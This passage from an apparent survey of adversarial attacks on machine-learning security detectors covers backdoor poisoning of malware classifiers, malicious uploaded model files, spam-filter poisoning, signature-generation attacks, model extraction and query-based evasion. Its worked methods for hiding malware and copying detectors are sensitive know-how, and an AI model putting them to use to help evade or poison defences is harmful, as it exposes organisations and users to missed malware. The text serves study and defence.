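According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and later inputs. The attacker first gets files with a trigger into the training set and afterwards puts the same trigger into malware. If f is the detector the vendor would have trained on clean data and f′ is the backdoored one, the attacker wants

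f′(x) = f(x) for every x without the trigger
f′(x + m) = benign for every malicious x

where m is the trigger, a chosen set of features and their values. The first line keeps the vendor from noticing that anything is wrong, and the second makes the attack useful. Researchers accordingly report two results, the performance on clean files and the success rate, which is the share of triggered malware that passes.

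Severi and colleagues carried out clean-label backdoor attacks on several malware classifiers. They put the trigger only into benign files, so that the model would learn to associate it with benign software. They chose the trigger using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's decisions. One strategy selects influential features and gives them values that are rare or that indicate neither class. The training data contains little other evidence about such values, so a few thousand poisoned files can determine what the model learns about them. A second strategy selects combinations of values that already occur in real benign files, which makes the poisoned files harder to distinguish from them.

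The main target was a model made of decision trees, trained on 600,000 Windows programs. With 6,000 poisoned files (1% of the training set) and a trigger of eight features, the best strategy reduced detection to less than 3% for triggered malware that the clean model had caught. With 1,500 poisoned files (0.25%), the model still missed more than half of this malware. Accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

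These results assume that the attacker can set any feature to any value found in benign files. Most of the 2,351 features are hashed, meaning that a function assigns strings and other items to numbered counters, so an attacker can't easily produce a chosen value. Severi and colleagues found only 17 features that they could edit independently in real programs. In their tests of defences, they built triggers from those 17 features and poisoned 1% of the training data. The most effective strategy let about 44% of triggered malware through, and the one that imitates real benign files let 17% through. An outlier filter removed all 6,000 poisoned files in the first case and 204 in the second, so the attacker had to give up effectiveness to stay hidden. The method also worked on other file types, including PDFs, where poisoning 1.5% of the classifier's training data let 79% of triggered malware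 through.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, reduced the poisoned fraction to 0.1% for a neural network trained on Android apps, or about 100 apps in a training set of about 100,000. They observed that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone else's malware, so they designed the trigger to work only in combination with traits that one malware family already shares.

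Finding such a trigger is a bilevel problem, because the best trigger and the poisoned model depend on each other. Yang and colleagues alternate between improving the trigger against a local model and retraining that model on benign apps that carry the new trigger, for up to 200 rounds. The attacker then discards the local model and submits the poisoned apps to the real vendor.

Across ten families, 74% to 98% of the attacker's malware evaded detection when it carried the trigger. The trigger was only partly selective, since it also let through 9% to 66% of other families' malware. It was least selective for families whose features resemble those of malware in general. When the researchers built the trigger into real apps using code from benign ones, the attack's success rates were 79% to 93% for the three families they tried. A tool that looks for backdoors in trained models did barely better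 than guessing on this attack, though it had identified the attack of Severi and colleagues fairly reliably.

The experiment favours the attacker in two ways. First, the main results assume full access to the training data and a local model of the same design as the target. When the attacker had only a tenth of the data, the success rate fell from 95% to 49% for one family, although it hardly changed for another. Second, Yang and colleagues split their apps at random to exclude the effect of time. A real attacker has to poison current training data and needs the trigger to still work on later malware.

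The newest work, *RAMP* (2026), suggests that the detector's design can matter more than the poisoned fraction. It attacks MalConv and its relative MalConvGCG, two neural networks that read a program's raw bytes, and strengthens the trigger with adversarial perturbations. With 1% of the data poisoned and the perturbations placed in padding, 73% of triggered malware got past MalConv, but only 14% got past MalConvGCG. A trigger without perturbations achieved 5% against MalConv. Raising the poisoned fraction to 10% left MalConv's figure at 73% and increased MalConvGCG's to 46%. Over five training runs with different random seeds, the 73% figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so an attacker who gets only one attempt can't count on the average.

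| Study | Detector | Poisoned fraction | Triggered malware that passes | Performance on clean files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues | Windows, decision trees | 1% | over 97% | accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points |
| Severi and colleagues | Android, linear | 2% | 57% | accuracy fell by at most 0.03 points |
| Yang and colleagues, features only | Android, neural network | 0.1% | 74–98% by family | F1 0.923–0.928, was 0.926 |
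| Yang and colleagues, real apps | Android, neural network | 0.1% | 79–93% by family | F1 0.926, was 0.926 |
| *RAMP* | raw bytes, MalConv | 1% | 73% | accuracy 98.75%, was 98.83% |
| *RAMP* | raw bytes, MalConvGCG | 1% | 14% | accuracy 98.71%, was 98.69% |

F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. In every row, clean performance is so close to the original that a vendor who checked only clean performance would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

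The success rates are harder to compare. Severi et al. and Yang et al. count only malware that the clean model catches, so every success is due to the backdoor. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025), which deals with images, averages the success rate over the whole clean test set. If this formula were applied literally to a malware detector whose test set is half benign, a trigger that had no effect would have a success rate of about 50%, because the detector would already classify the benign files as benign.

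*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) separates the choice of a trigger's values from the choice of its features and of the files that carry it. Earlier experiments tended to vary these together. For network traffic, most intrusion detectors receive only packet statistics, so *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) points out that the attacker has to create packets whose statistics contain the trigger. Both *PCAP-Backdoor* and *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), which tests a defence for intrusion detectors, describe attackers who also change the labels. These attackers are more capable than those in the malware studies, so the results shouldn't be taken as evidence about attackers who can only submit samples.

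A record of a backdoor attack should therefore name both training and deployment. Listing only training would leave out that the attacker must still be able to alter the malware without breaking it, months after submitting the poisoned files. It would also leave out that the defender can stop the attack at either stage, by keeping the poisoned files out of the training set or by recognising the trigger later.

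### Models and libraries compromised before delivery

The first backdoor studies assumed that the victim outsourced training to the attacker or downloaded a model the attacker had prepared. Severi and colleagues considered this unlikely for security companies, which tend to train their own models, and Yang and colleagues agree that antivirus companies seldom use public pretrained ones. But smaller companies may not have the data to train a detector from scratch, and even companies that train their own still depend on other people's software libraries.

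When a company downloads a detector that was attacked during training, the attack is over before the company gets involved. Vassilev and colleagues place an attacker's control of the model's parameters and training code in the training stage. This is accurate about when the model was trained, but it is little help to a buyer who never saw the training. For predictive models, their index of attacks instead gives "supply chain attacks" a separate heading alongside availability violations, integrity violations and privacy compromises. It is the only one of the four headings that names a route of attack rather than a kind of harm.

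*Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) divides the stages more finely into pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference. This division suits the buyer better because its stages reflect what the defender has to work with. At the post-training stage, for example, the defender has a model that may contain a backdoor and perhaps a small set of clean data. Wu and colleagues use "inference" for what Vassilev and colleagues call deployment, and "deployment" for the point at which the finished model is installed on a device and an attacker might tamper with its stored weights. Such tampering involves neither training data nor altered inputs. Someone with write access to the toy detector's file could add a weight of −5 for a rare string, creating the same backdoor that a poisoner would need many training files to create.

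A compromised model file can also contain ordinary malicious code, which runs when somebody loads the model. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, looked for such files among 145,000 models uploaded to three public platforms between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Their tool, ModelShield, loads and runs each model in isolation and records what it does to the operating system. It found 41 malicious models, all from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the 105,000 models sampled from that platform. One of them gave its author remote control of the machine that loaded it. That model had gone undetected for three days and been downloaded 108 times before ModelShield detected it.

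Four existing scanners caught between 29% and 93% of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield detected. These percentages exclude any malicious models it missed, so they can't show how it compares overall with the best of the four.

These files can harm anyone who loads them, whether the model inside is a malware detector or an image generator, and Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity. ModelShield would miss a backdoor in the weights, because it reports a model only when it observes a harmful action on the system, and a detector that wrongly passes a file containing the trigger takes no such action. Some file formats, such as SafeTensors, prevent a model from running code when it loads, but they do not remove a backdoor from its weights.

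Even vendors who train everything themselves can be attacked through the libraries they use. Vassilev and colleagues list control of source code as a separate capability, which includes changing the learning algorithm, its random number generator or third-party components. An attacker with this access could make the training program insert the −5 weight each time it saves a model. The vendor could check every training file and label and find nothing wrong, and retraining on fresh data would insert the backdoor again.

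## What the attacker wants: missed threats, false alarms or stolen information

An attacker who can write a new weight into the toy detector can choose the weight's sign. A weight of −5 for a rare string creates a backdoor, which leads to missed threats, while a weight of +5 causes false alarms by making the detector flag harmless programs that contain the string. If the string comes from a competitor's signed installer, the +5 weight raises the installer's score from −1.0 to 4.0 and the detector blocks it. Both attacks happen at the same stage and need the same access. An attacker who only copies the weights causes neither missed threats nor false alarms, but gets a detector that another company paid to develop.

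### Broad and narrow definitions of the goals

Most schemes group these outcomes into integrity, availability and confidentiality. An integrity attack causes the detector to make the errors the attacker wants, an availability attack makes it unusable, and a confidentiality attack extracts secret information from it.

Barreno and colleagues define the first two more narrowly, by the kind of error the detector makes. They give the system that the detector protects an integrity goal (keeping attackers away from its assets) and an availability goal (keeping them from disrupting normal operation). A false negative violates the integrity goal because it lets malware reach the assets. A false positive tends to violate the availability goal because it denies somebody a legitimate file or message. In one of their examples, a merchant wants a security product to block a competitor's customers as intruders.

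The later definitions don't mention the kind of error. Rosenberg and colleagues refer to wrong output or blocked use, while Vassilev and colleagues refer to predictions that suit the attacker or a loss of timely, reliable access to the system's services.

Getting the installer blocked is an availability attack under the narrow definition, because it causes a false positive. It fits better as an integrity attack under the NIST definitions, because the attacker chose which wrong answer the detector would give and everyone can still use the detector. Rosenberg and colleagues' definitions seem to allow both, since the detector is wrong about one input and also blocks a regular use of the system.

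The broad definitions describe the detector more accurately, because one wrong answer doesn't make it unusable. But they no longer distinguish between an attacker who wants a missed threat and one who wants a false alarm. Defenders need to know which, because raising the toy detector's threshold makes it harder for an attacker to get the installer blocked but easier to get malware through. A record of an attack should therefore name the error as well as the goal.

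### The detector and the system behind it

Malware authors usually evade a detector as a means to another goal. Ransomware has to get past the detector, which is an integrity attack on the detector, but its author makes money by locking victims out of their files, which is an attack on availability. The same three added strings would work equally well for a keylogger, which records what someone types in order to steal passwords.

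Researchers studying evasion can therefore classify it as an integrity attack whatever the malware does afterwards. A company assessing its risks also has to record the harm to the protected system, because the precautions it needs depend on that harm. Backups, for example, help against missed ransomware but not against a missed keylogger that steals passwords.

### Poisoning a spam filter with ordinary words

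An attacker can also aim to disable a spam filter so that spam gets through. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter downloaded more than 700,000 times. They assumed that the attacker could write any message body but had little control over the headers, and that the filter would always train on the attacker's messages as spam, which is the correct label.

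SpamBayes gives each word w a score based on how often it has appeared in spam:

P(w) = N_H × N_S(w) / (N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain w. The filter moves this score towards a default value if the word appears only a few times in the training set. It then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it labels a message legitimate if the score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

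Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word appears in 20 legitimate messages and no spam. Its score before the adjustment is 0. If the attacker sends 101 messages that contain the word, the score rises to 0.83. The same attack on a common word that appears in 1,000 legitimate messages and 200 spam messages raises its score only from 0.17 to 0.23. The scores of rare words are the easiest to corrupt, but Huang and colleagues point out that these words are also less likely to appear in the next legitimate message.

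The dictionary attack deals with this by putting a huge number of words into every attack message. Adding a word does not weaken the attack's effect on the others, so length is the attacker's only reason to leave any out. Nelson and colleagues tested one version with 98,568 words from an English dictionary and another with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups whose posts include slang and misspellings. When attack messages made up 1% of a training set of about 10,000, the Usenet version caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

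Barreno and colleagues later published a fuller breakdown for inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% attack messages. The last row shows a simulated ideal attack that contains every possible word.

| Words in the attack | Legitimate mail passed | Legitimate mail marked unsure | Legitimate mail marked spam | Spam marked spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
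| Usenet | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The poisoned filter catches more spam than the clean one, because the attack raises the scores of nearly all messages. Someone who monitored only missed spam would conclude that the filter had improved. Huang and colleagues define an availability attack as one that causes many errors of both kinds. This attack fits that definition poorly, because it reduces missed spam and makes the filter useless through false positives alone.

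The 1% figure makes the attack look harder to notice than it is. When the Usenet messages made up 2% of the training set, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original messages together. Nelson and colleagues did not consider whether somebody inspecting the training data would notice the Usenet messages and remove them.

The paper's second attack, the focused attack, aims to block a particular message. For example, a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid could send the customer spam containing the names of the rival's company, products and employees. The contractor doesn't need to guess every word. In the later experiments with 1% attack messages, when the attacker guessed half of the target's words, the filter marked 23% of targets as spam and 71% as unsure. With 90% of the words, it marked 79% as spam and the rest as unsure.

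The 2008 results were weaker. In an inbox of 5,000 messages, 100 attack messages containing half of the words caused the filter to misclassify the target 32% of the time. With 300 attack messages containing 30% of the words, the filter changed its decision on 60% of targets. The paper describes these 300 messages as 16% of the training set, but they would be 6% of 5,000. Because the two sets of results differ, the experiments are better evidence that the attack can work than of how often it would succeed.

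Nelson and colleagues call both the dictionary attack and the focused attack availability attacks, since both cause false positives. But the focused attack is an integrity attack if classified by its effect on the filter, because the filter still works for other mail. Vassilev and colleagues likewise list targeted poisoning, which aims at a few chosen samples, under integrity. The dictionary attack does attack the filter's availability, but a spammer may use it to get spam delivered, which is also the goal of evasion. Once enough legitimate mail has disappeared, the owner is likely to turn the filter off.

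### Blocking legitimate traffic and exhausting the detector

A detector that writes its own blocking rules gives attackers another way to cause false alarms. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) studied systems that observe new computer worms and write signatures to filter them out. They showed that an attacker can use such a system to cause denial of service on the network it protects.

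Barreno and colleagues describe this attack on one of these systems, Autograph. Autograph first identifies infected machines by their behaviour, especially scanning the network for other machines, and then derives blocking rules from the traffic those machines send. The attacker scans the network from a machine they control so that Autograph classifies that machine as infected. The machine then sends traffic that resembles legitimate requests to a service. Autograph derives a rule from this traffic, and the rule blocks real users of the service.

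An attacker may not need to influence training. Barreno and colleagues imagine an intrusion prevention system whose policy is to block any machine that launches an attack. An attacker could send it intrusions that appear to come from a legitimate machine. The model would correctly classify the traffic as malicious, but the system would block the legitimate machine.

Attackers can also try to make a detector too slow to use. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "energy-latency attacks" for inputs built to waste computation, and note that the attacker only needs to be able to query the model. The examples they mention come from computer vision and language processing. In security, Barreno and colleagues suggested a hypothetical case in which a spammer sends many emails with images to a filter that analyses images slowly. If the filter takes 10 milliseconds to scan a text-only email and one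 second to scan an image, each image takes as long as 100 text-only emails, and one image per second keeps the filter fully occupied.

The effect depends on how the mail system handles the backlog. If it holds messages until the scanner is free, legitimate mail arrives late. If it delivers them unscanned, spam gets through without the attacker having to disguise it. Some designs limit the problem. For example, Magika, the file-type model used in Gmail, reads at most 1,536 bytes of a file, so it reads no more of a huge file than of a moderately sized one. But this does not limit the computation needed by the specialised scanner that runs afterwards.

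In 2010 Barreno and colleagues wrote that availability attacks on learned components at the deployment stage were uncommon. They suspected that an attacker who can't influence training has easier ways to cause a denial of service. The vision and language results show that inputs can slow a neural network, but not how much this would add to ordinary methods of overloading a mail server or network monitor.

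### Two hard cases: alert floods and a flagged system file

Suppose a company's analysts can investigate 100 alerts a day and normally receive 50, one of which concerns a real intrusion. An attacker sends the company enough old, well-known malware to trigger another 1,950 alerts. The analysts can now investigate only 100 of the 2,000 alerts, so if they choose at random, they have a 5% chance of picking the intrusion.

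All 1,950 extra alerts are correct, so the flood does not fit a definition of availability attacks that requires classification errors. It fits the NIST definition if the detector's "services" include getting its alerts to someone who can act on them. That interpretation seems reasonable because a company buys a detector to stop intrusions. The flood is then an attack on the availability of the whole detection process, though it does not degrade the model itself.

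Barreno and colleagues give a related example that is harder to accept as an attack on a detector. A spammer sends out a campaign with the victim's address as the sender, and the victim's inbox fills with bounced messages, out-of-office replies and complaints. None of these is spam, so the filter is right to pass them. Unlike the alert flood, which works only because the detector raises alerts, this flood would be just as bad for someone with no filter, so it is better described as an ordinary attack on the mail system.

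In the second hard case, a detector mistakes one benign file for malware and quarantines it on 5,000 of a company's computers, which cannot start without it. If the vendor made a mistake, there is no attacker and the goals do not apply. If someone poisoned the training data to cause the error, the broad definitions make it an integrity attack on the detector, which still classifies other files as before, even though the company can no longer use those computers.

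Counting errors would understate how serious this attack is. A detector that wrongly flags one benign file in 100,000 has a very low false-positive rate, even if that file is on every computer. The framework of Barreno and colleagues can represent the damage because it weights each error separately, and a targeted attack concentrates the damage on a few inputs.

| Case | Error | Goal by kind of error | Goal by effect on the detector | Harm to the system |
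|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised ransomware | one missed threat | integrity | integrity | files become inaccessible |
| Dictionary attack | many false alarms | availability | availability | mail goes missing, or spam arrives |
| Focused attack | one false alarm | availability | integrity | one message goes missing |
| Autograph attack | false alarms for one service | availability | integrity | users can't reach the service |
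| Poisoning against a system file | one false alarm | availability | integrity | computers don't start |
| Alert flood | none | no clear category | availability of the detection process | an intrusion goes unnoticed |

### Any wrong label, a chosen label, or only inputs with a trigger

Targeting describes more precisely the result an attacker needs. As with the toy detector, label-indiscriminate and label-targeted attacks are the same when there are only two labels. If a detector gives "malicious" a probability of p, it gives "benign" 1 − p, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount.

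With three labels, an attack can cause a wrong label without causing a missed threat. Suppose a classifier gives a file probabilities of 0.60 for ransomware, 0.30 for spyware and 0.10 for benign, and an attacker's changes turn these into 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. The classifier now wrongly labels the file as spyware, which is enough for a label-indiscriminate attack. But a security product would still block the file, so a malware author would gain nothing.

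The "unsure" label in SpamBayes has a similar effect. When the focused attacker guessed 30% of the target's words, the filter mislabelled about 70% of the targets but marked only 5.2% as spam. Whether the attack succeeded on the messages marked unsure depends on the mail program, since some programs move them to a separate folder and others leave them in the inbox.

The number of labels also affects whether an attack on one model works on others. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research in which inputs altered to cause any wrong label often fooled other models too, but inputs altered to cause a particular label rarely produced that label in other models. Makers of detectors with two labels can't rely on this difficulty, because the only wrong label for a malicious file is "benign", which is the one the attacker wants.

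Feature-targeted attacks, or backdoors, limit which inputs are affected but not which label the model assigns, so an attack can be both feature-targeted and label-targeted. For a detector with two labels, the useful distinction is therefore whether the attack requires a trigger.

### Stealing data and models

In a confidentiality attack, the attacker seeks information about the training data or the model. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on training data by what the attacker learns, such as the content of records (data reconstruction), whether a particular record was in the training set (membership inference), or facts about the data as a whole (property inference). Barreno and colleagues note that even a spam filter's treatment of certain keywords may reveal what its users write about and who sends them mail. For instance, if a company's filter treats another firm's name as strong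 evidence that mail is legitimate, an outsider who can probe the filter may guess that the two firms are doing business.

Model extraction is easiest to follow with a linear model, whose score is

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

There are n weights and one constant, so an attacker who sees exact scores needs n + 1 suitable queries to solve for all of them. For the toy detector, a file with none of the four features scores −1.0, which is the constant. A file that only requests privileges scores 1.0, so that weight is 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2.0. A file that is only packed scores 0.5, one with only a benign string scores −1.9, and one that is only signed scores −3.0. Subtracting the constant from each gives the other three weights. Any n + 1 files, all of which can be harmless, will work if the attacker can compute their features and no file's equation follows from the others.

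If the detector reveals only its decisions, the attacker can't recover the scale of the weights, because multiplying all the weights and the constant by ten wouldn't change any decision. For continuous features, the attacker can take one flagged and one passed input and repeatedly halve the gap between them by testing the midpoint. Ten queries locate a point on the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original distance. With n features, n such points generally determine the whole boundary, so about 10n queries give a close approximation.

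The toy detector's features are discrete and have only 32 possible combinations, so an attacker can query all 32 and predict every future decision without knowing the exact weights. For example, changing the weight for benign strings from −0.9 to −0.95 would not change any of the 32 decisions. This is why the definition of model extraction includes recovering a model's behaviour as well as its parameters.

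Real malware detectors are much harder to copy. In *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, Rigaki and Garcia (2022) studied attacks that use active learning, in which the attacker trains a rough surrogate, uses it to choose the most informative files to query next, and retrains it on the answers. They point out that antivirus products are very complex, that malware keeps changing, and that detectors must have very low false-positive rates.

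The last condition makes simple measures of agreement misleading. Suppose an antivirus product flags one benign file in 1,000, and a surrogate agrees with it on 99% of benign files. The surrogate disagrees on ten files in 1,000, so it could flag as many as eleven, which is eleven times the product's false-positive rate. A competitor would struggle to sell such a surrogate, but the false alarms might not matter to a malware author, who needs malware altered to pass the surrogate to pass the product too. Agreement on ordinary benign files is little evidence of that.

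### Extraction as a goal or a step towards evasion

Barreno and colleagues recognised that an attacker may want the information itself, such as personal details contained in the model, or want to use it to attack the system more effectively later. They described an earlier method by Lowd and Meek in which the attacker reverse-engineers a classifier to find the input that best serves the attacker among those the classifier lets through.

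Later work links model extraction and evasion more closely. In *MEME Algorithm*, Rigaki and Garcia combine model extraction with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and reward, to generate evasive malware more effectively. In *Enhancing Cybersecurity with MEME*, they conclude that the method produces malware that evades antivirus systems and also trains a surrogate of the target.

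Extraction is the attacker's goal if they would stop after copying the detector, and otherwise it is a step towards another goal. A competitor who wants to avoid the cost of developing a detector might stop there, but a malware author would go on to use the copy. The defender has lost a trade secret either way, and a thief may sell the copy to someone with a different aim.

Extraction isn't always worthwhile. In the toy example, finding the malicious program's three-string disguise by trial takes three queries, while recovering the weights takes five. But an attacker with many programs to disguise would have to repeat that search for each one, while a good copy of the detector allows unlimited tests without alerting the vendor. The copy becomes less useful when the vendor retrains the detector.

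When an attacker extracts a model as a step towards an integrity attack, the record should list both the extraction, which is a confidentiality attack, and the integrity attack that follows. The extraction changes what the attacker knows during the second attack. Rosenberg and colleagues note that attackers can gain white-box knowledge from inside information or by reverse-engineering the model. A study that gives the attacker the model's weights leaves out the effort needed to obtain that knowledge.

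## What the attacker knows about the detector

What a malware author knows about the detector determines whether they can calculate the three-string disguise or must find it by trial. Researchers usually call an attack white-box if the attacker has full inside knowledge, grey-box if they have some and black-box if they have none, whether or not they can query the detector. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence in use.

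### Why one word is too coarse

A detector has features, a learning algorithm, fitted parameters, training data, scores and perhaps a defence, and an attacker can know some of these without knowing the others. Suppose one malware author knows the toy detector's four features but not their weights, while another sees the scores but doesn't know the features. Rosenberg and colleagues would call both grey-box attackers. The author who knows the features will think of adding benign strings but can't tell how many the program needs. The author who sees the scores may waste a query on changing the program's icon, which leaves the score at 2.5, but will notice if an added string lowers it to 1.6.

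Researchers also disagree about which attacks are grey-box and which are black-box. Rosenberg and colleagues classify attacks that use the detector's scores as grey-box, whereas NIST lists them as black-box because the attacker needs only an interface that is open to normal users. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, found that earlier work also used "black-box" for attackers who know different amounts about the detector's features. One such attacker knows all the features, while another has only the raw data from which the detector computes them.

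Their alternative, the FAIL framework, describes an attacker along four dimensions:

- Features: the set R of features that the attacker can read. Can the defender keep some features, or their exact values, secret?
- Algorithm: the learning algorithm A′ that the attacker uses in place of the real one. Does the attacker know the type of model, the training method and the parameters?
- Instances: the labelled examples S′ that the attacker has. Do they include all, part or none of the training set, and are they enough to train a good model?
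- Leverage: the set W of features that the attacker can change. What side effects do the changes have?

An attacker with incomplete knowledge trains a surrogate model with A′ on S′, using only the features in R. They prepare an attack that changes only the features in W, test it on the surrogate, and hope that it works on the real detector. Leverage is a capability rather than knowledge, because an attacker may know that a valid signature would lower the toy detector's score by 2.0 and still have no way to get one.

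FAIL is also useful for checking what a published study has assumed. For each dimension, Suciu and colleagues ask whether the study states the attacker's limits and whether it tests them. For example, Carlini states that the attacker in one evasion attack needs the model and its parameters. The attack doesn't need the training set, so that dimension is irrelevant, but the study never discusses whether the attacker knows the features. Suciu and colleagues count such an omission as an implicit assumption.

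The researchers then measured how much each kind of ignorance hinders an attacker who poisons Drebin, the Android malware detector. In each of 1,717 attacks, the attacker tried to get one particular malicious app past the retrained detector by adding up to 425 benign apps, about 0.5% of the training set, each with ten features copied from the malicious app. The attack requires these added apps to be labelled benign. The researchers built such apps from existing benign ones and submitted them to VirusTotal. Where VirusTotal still considered the original app benign, it also labelled the modified version benign 89% of the time.

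An attacker with full knowledge succeeded about half the time. One who knew only 20% or 60% of Drebin's 545,333 features succeeded at most 12% of the time, because a surrogate trained on only those features imitated the real detector poorly. Hiding features and limiting which ones the attacker could change reduced success the most. Hiding the algorithm's settings was less effective, since the attacker could compensate by adding more apps.

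More knowledge did not always mean more success. When Suciu and colleagues poisoned an image classifier, an attacker with 70% of the training set prepared more attacks that would have worked than one with all of it. Random variation between training runs may explain this, but the finding is a reason not to assume that each increase in knowledge makes the measured result worse for the defender.

FAIL has no dimension for what the detector reveals when queried, and it treats the number of queries as a separate budget constraint. It also has no dimension for the attacker's knowledge of the defence, though a defence that hides or alters features is covered under features.

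### Four levels of knowledge about PDFrate

Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, tested attacks made with partial knowledge against PDFrate, a detector in use at the time. PDFrate was a research service to which anyone could submit a PDF. It ran 1,000 decision trees on the file and reported the percentage that classified it as malicious. The study names each scenario by the components the attacker knows, using F for the features, T for the training data and C for the classification algorithm and its settings. A letter is included if the attacker knows enough about that component to gain a substantial advantage.

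The letters allow eight scenarios, and Šrndić and Laskov tested the four that include F. Even in these, the attacker's knowledge of the features was incomplete. PDFrate used 202 features, but its makers had described only 135, and the researchers' software could deliberately change 68. Attackers without T used PDFs that the researchers had collected.

They tried two attacks on 100 malicious PDFs. In the mimicry attack, they changed a malicious file's features to resemble those of a benign file. They repeated this with 30 benign files, tested the results on a local model and submitted the best one. In the surrogate attack, they trained a different kind of model, a support vector machine, and followed its gradient towards lower scores while staying close to known benign files. They could not use this gradient method on a copy of PDFrate, because a set of decision trees has no usable gradient.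 The table shows the median scores they reported.

| Scenario | What the attacker knows | Attack | Median PDFrate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | | almost 100% |
| F | features | mimicry | 42% |
| F | features | surrogate | 33–34% |
| FC | features and algorithm | mimicry | 37% |
| FT | features and training data | surrogate | 29% |
| FTC | all three | mimicry | 28% |

PDFrate had no published threshold, so these scores don't directly give the number of malicious files it would have missed. With a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the altered files would have passed in every attack except mimicry in scenario F.

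Knowing the algorithm and training data in addition to the features lowered the best median score by only about six percentage points. But the training data also gave the attacker a reliable way to check the attack in advance, which would be useful to an attacker who gets only one attempt. In scenario FC, the attacker's local copy gave the altered files a median score of about 18%, while PDFrate gave them 37%. In scenario FTC, the two scores were 29% and 28%.

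Šrndić and Laskov conclude that knowledge of the features contributes most to the attacker's success. Their experiment can't establish this, because the attacker had that knowledge in all four scenarios, but it does show that knowing two thirds of the features was enough to do serious damage. Suciu and colleagues varied feature knowledge and found that hiding 40% of the features defeated most attacks. They were poisoning an Android detector, whereas Šrndić and Laskov were evading a PDF detector, so the two results don't yield a rule about how many features a vendor should hide.

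Which features the vendor hides matters as well as how many. When the vendor hides one of the toy detector's four features, a malware author can still find the three-string disguise if the hidden feature is the signature, but will probably miss it if the hidden feature is the count of benign strings.

PDFrate was also an easier target than most products because its makers had documented much of it, one of its training sets was public, and the model under attack did not change. However, the 100 malicious files came from the public training set, which should have made them harder to disguise.

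### Making up for missing knowledge

An attacker who knows a differentiable model, such as a neural network, can calculate the gradient and move the sample's features in the direction that lowers the score fastest:

new x = x − ε × gradient of the score at x

where ε sets the size of the step. The toy detector's gradient is (2.0, 1.5, −0.9, −2.0), so moving against it means requesting no privileges, unpacking the code, adding benign strings and obtaining a signature. The attacker then picks from these the changes that they can actually make.

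If the attacker doesn't know the model but can see its scores, they can estimate the gradient one feature at a time:

gradient for feature i ≈ [f(x + h eᵢ) − f(x − h eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is the score, h is a small change, and eᵢ means that the change affects only feature i. Suppose the malicious program contains one benign string and h is one string. The program scores 0.7 with two benign strings and 2.5 with none, so the estimate is (0.7 − 2.5) / 2 = −0.9, which is the exact weight. The estimate would only be approximate for a curved score, and it may be zero for a score made from decision trees, because such scores change in jumps and h can be too small to cross one.

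An attacker who sees only the detector's decisions can start from a version of the malware that passes and undo changes as long as it still passes. The malicious program with three benign strings and a signature scores −2.2 and passes. Without the signature it scores −0.2 and still passes, so the attacker can leave the signature out. Also removing a string raises the score to 0.7 and the detector flags the program, so the attacker puts the string back. NIST describes more refined methods that search along the boundary between the two decisions for a sample closer to the original.

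Transfer requires no output from the target. The attacker trains a surrogate, finds an input that fools it, and submits that input to the real detector. Suppose a surrogate of the toy detector has every weight right except the one for benign strings, which it puts at −1.3 instead of −0.9. The surrogate gives the program with two strings a score of −0.1, but the real detector gives it 0.7 and flags it. An attacker who allows for such errors adds a third string, which lowers the surrogate's score to −1.4 and the real one to −0.2. Inputs that fool the surrogate by a wider margin are therefore more likely to fool the real detector.

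Researchers do not fully understand why attacks transfer between models that differ much more than these two. Rosenberg and colleagues cite the suggestion that models trained on similar data come to rely on the same fragile patterns, whatever their design. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) derives an upper limit on how successful a transferred evasion or poisoning attack can be. According to NIST's summary, the main factors are the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity.

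### Queries as a budget

The methods need different numbers of queries. The table lists these numbers for the malicious program, assuming that the attacker can add strings and that the surrogate is good enough.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the weights | 0 |
| Estimation from scores | scores, and a guess that each string counts equally | 2 |
| Search from decisions | flag or pass | 3 |
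| Transfer | data to train a surrogate | 0 |

The attacker makes two queries for the estimate, one with no benign strings in the program and one with a single benign string. The second score is 0.9 lower, so the attacker can work out that three strings will be enough.

Estimating each part of the gradient separately takes more queries the more features a detector has. With the 2,568 features in the malware benchmark of Joyce and colleagues, a single step would take 5,136 queries. Other methods need fewer, and NIST reports that recent ones typically use fewer than 1,000 queries in total. That figure is for learned classifiers in general and may be too low for malware, since many of the altered samples that such methods propose would not run.

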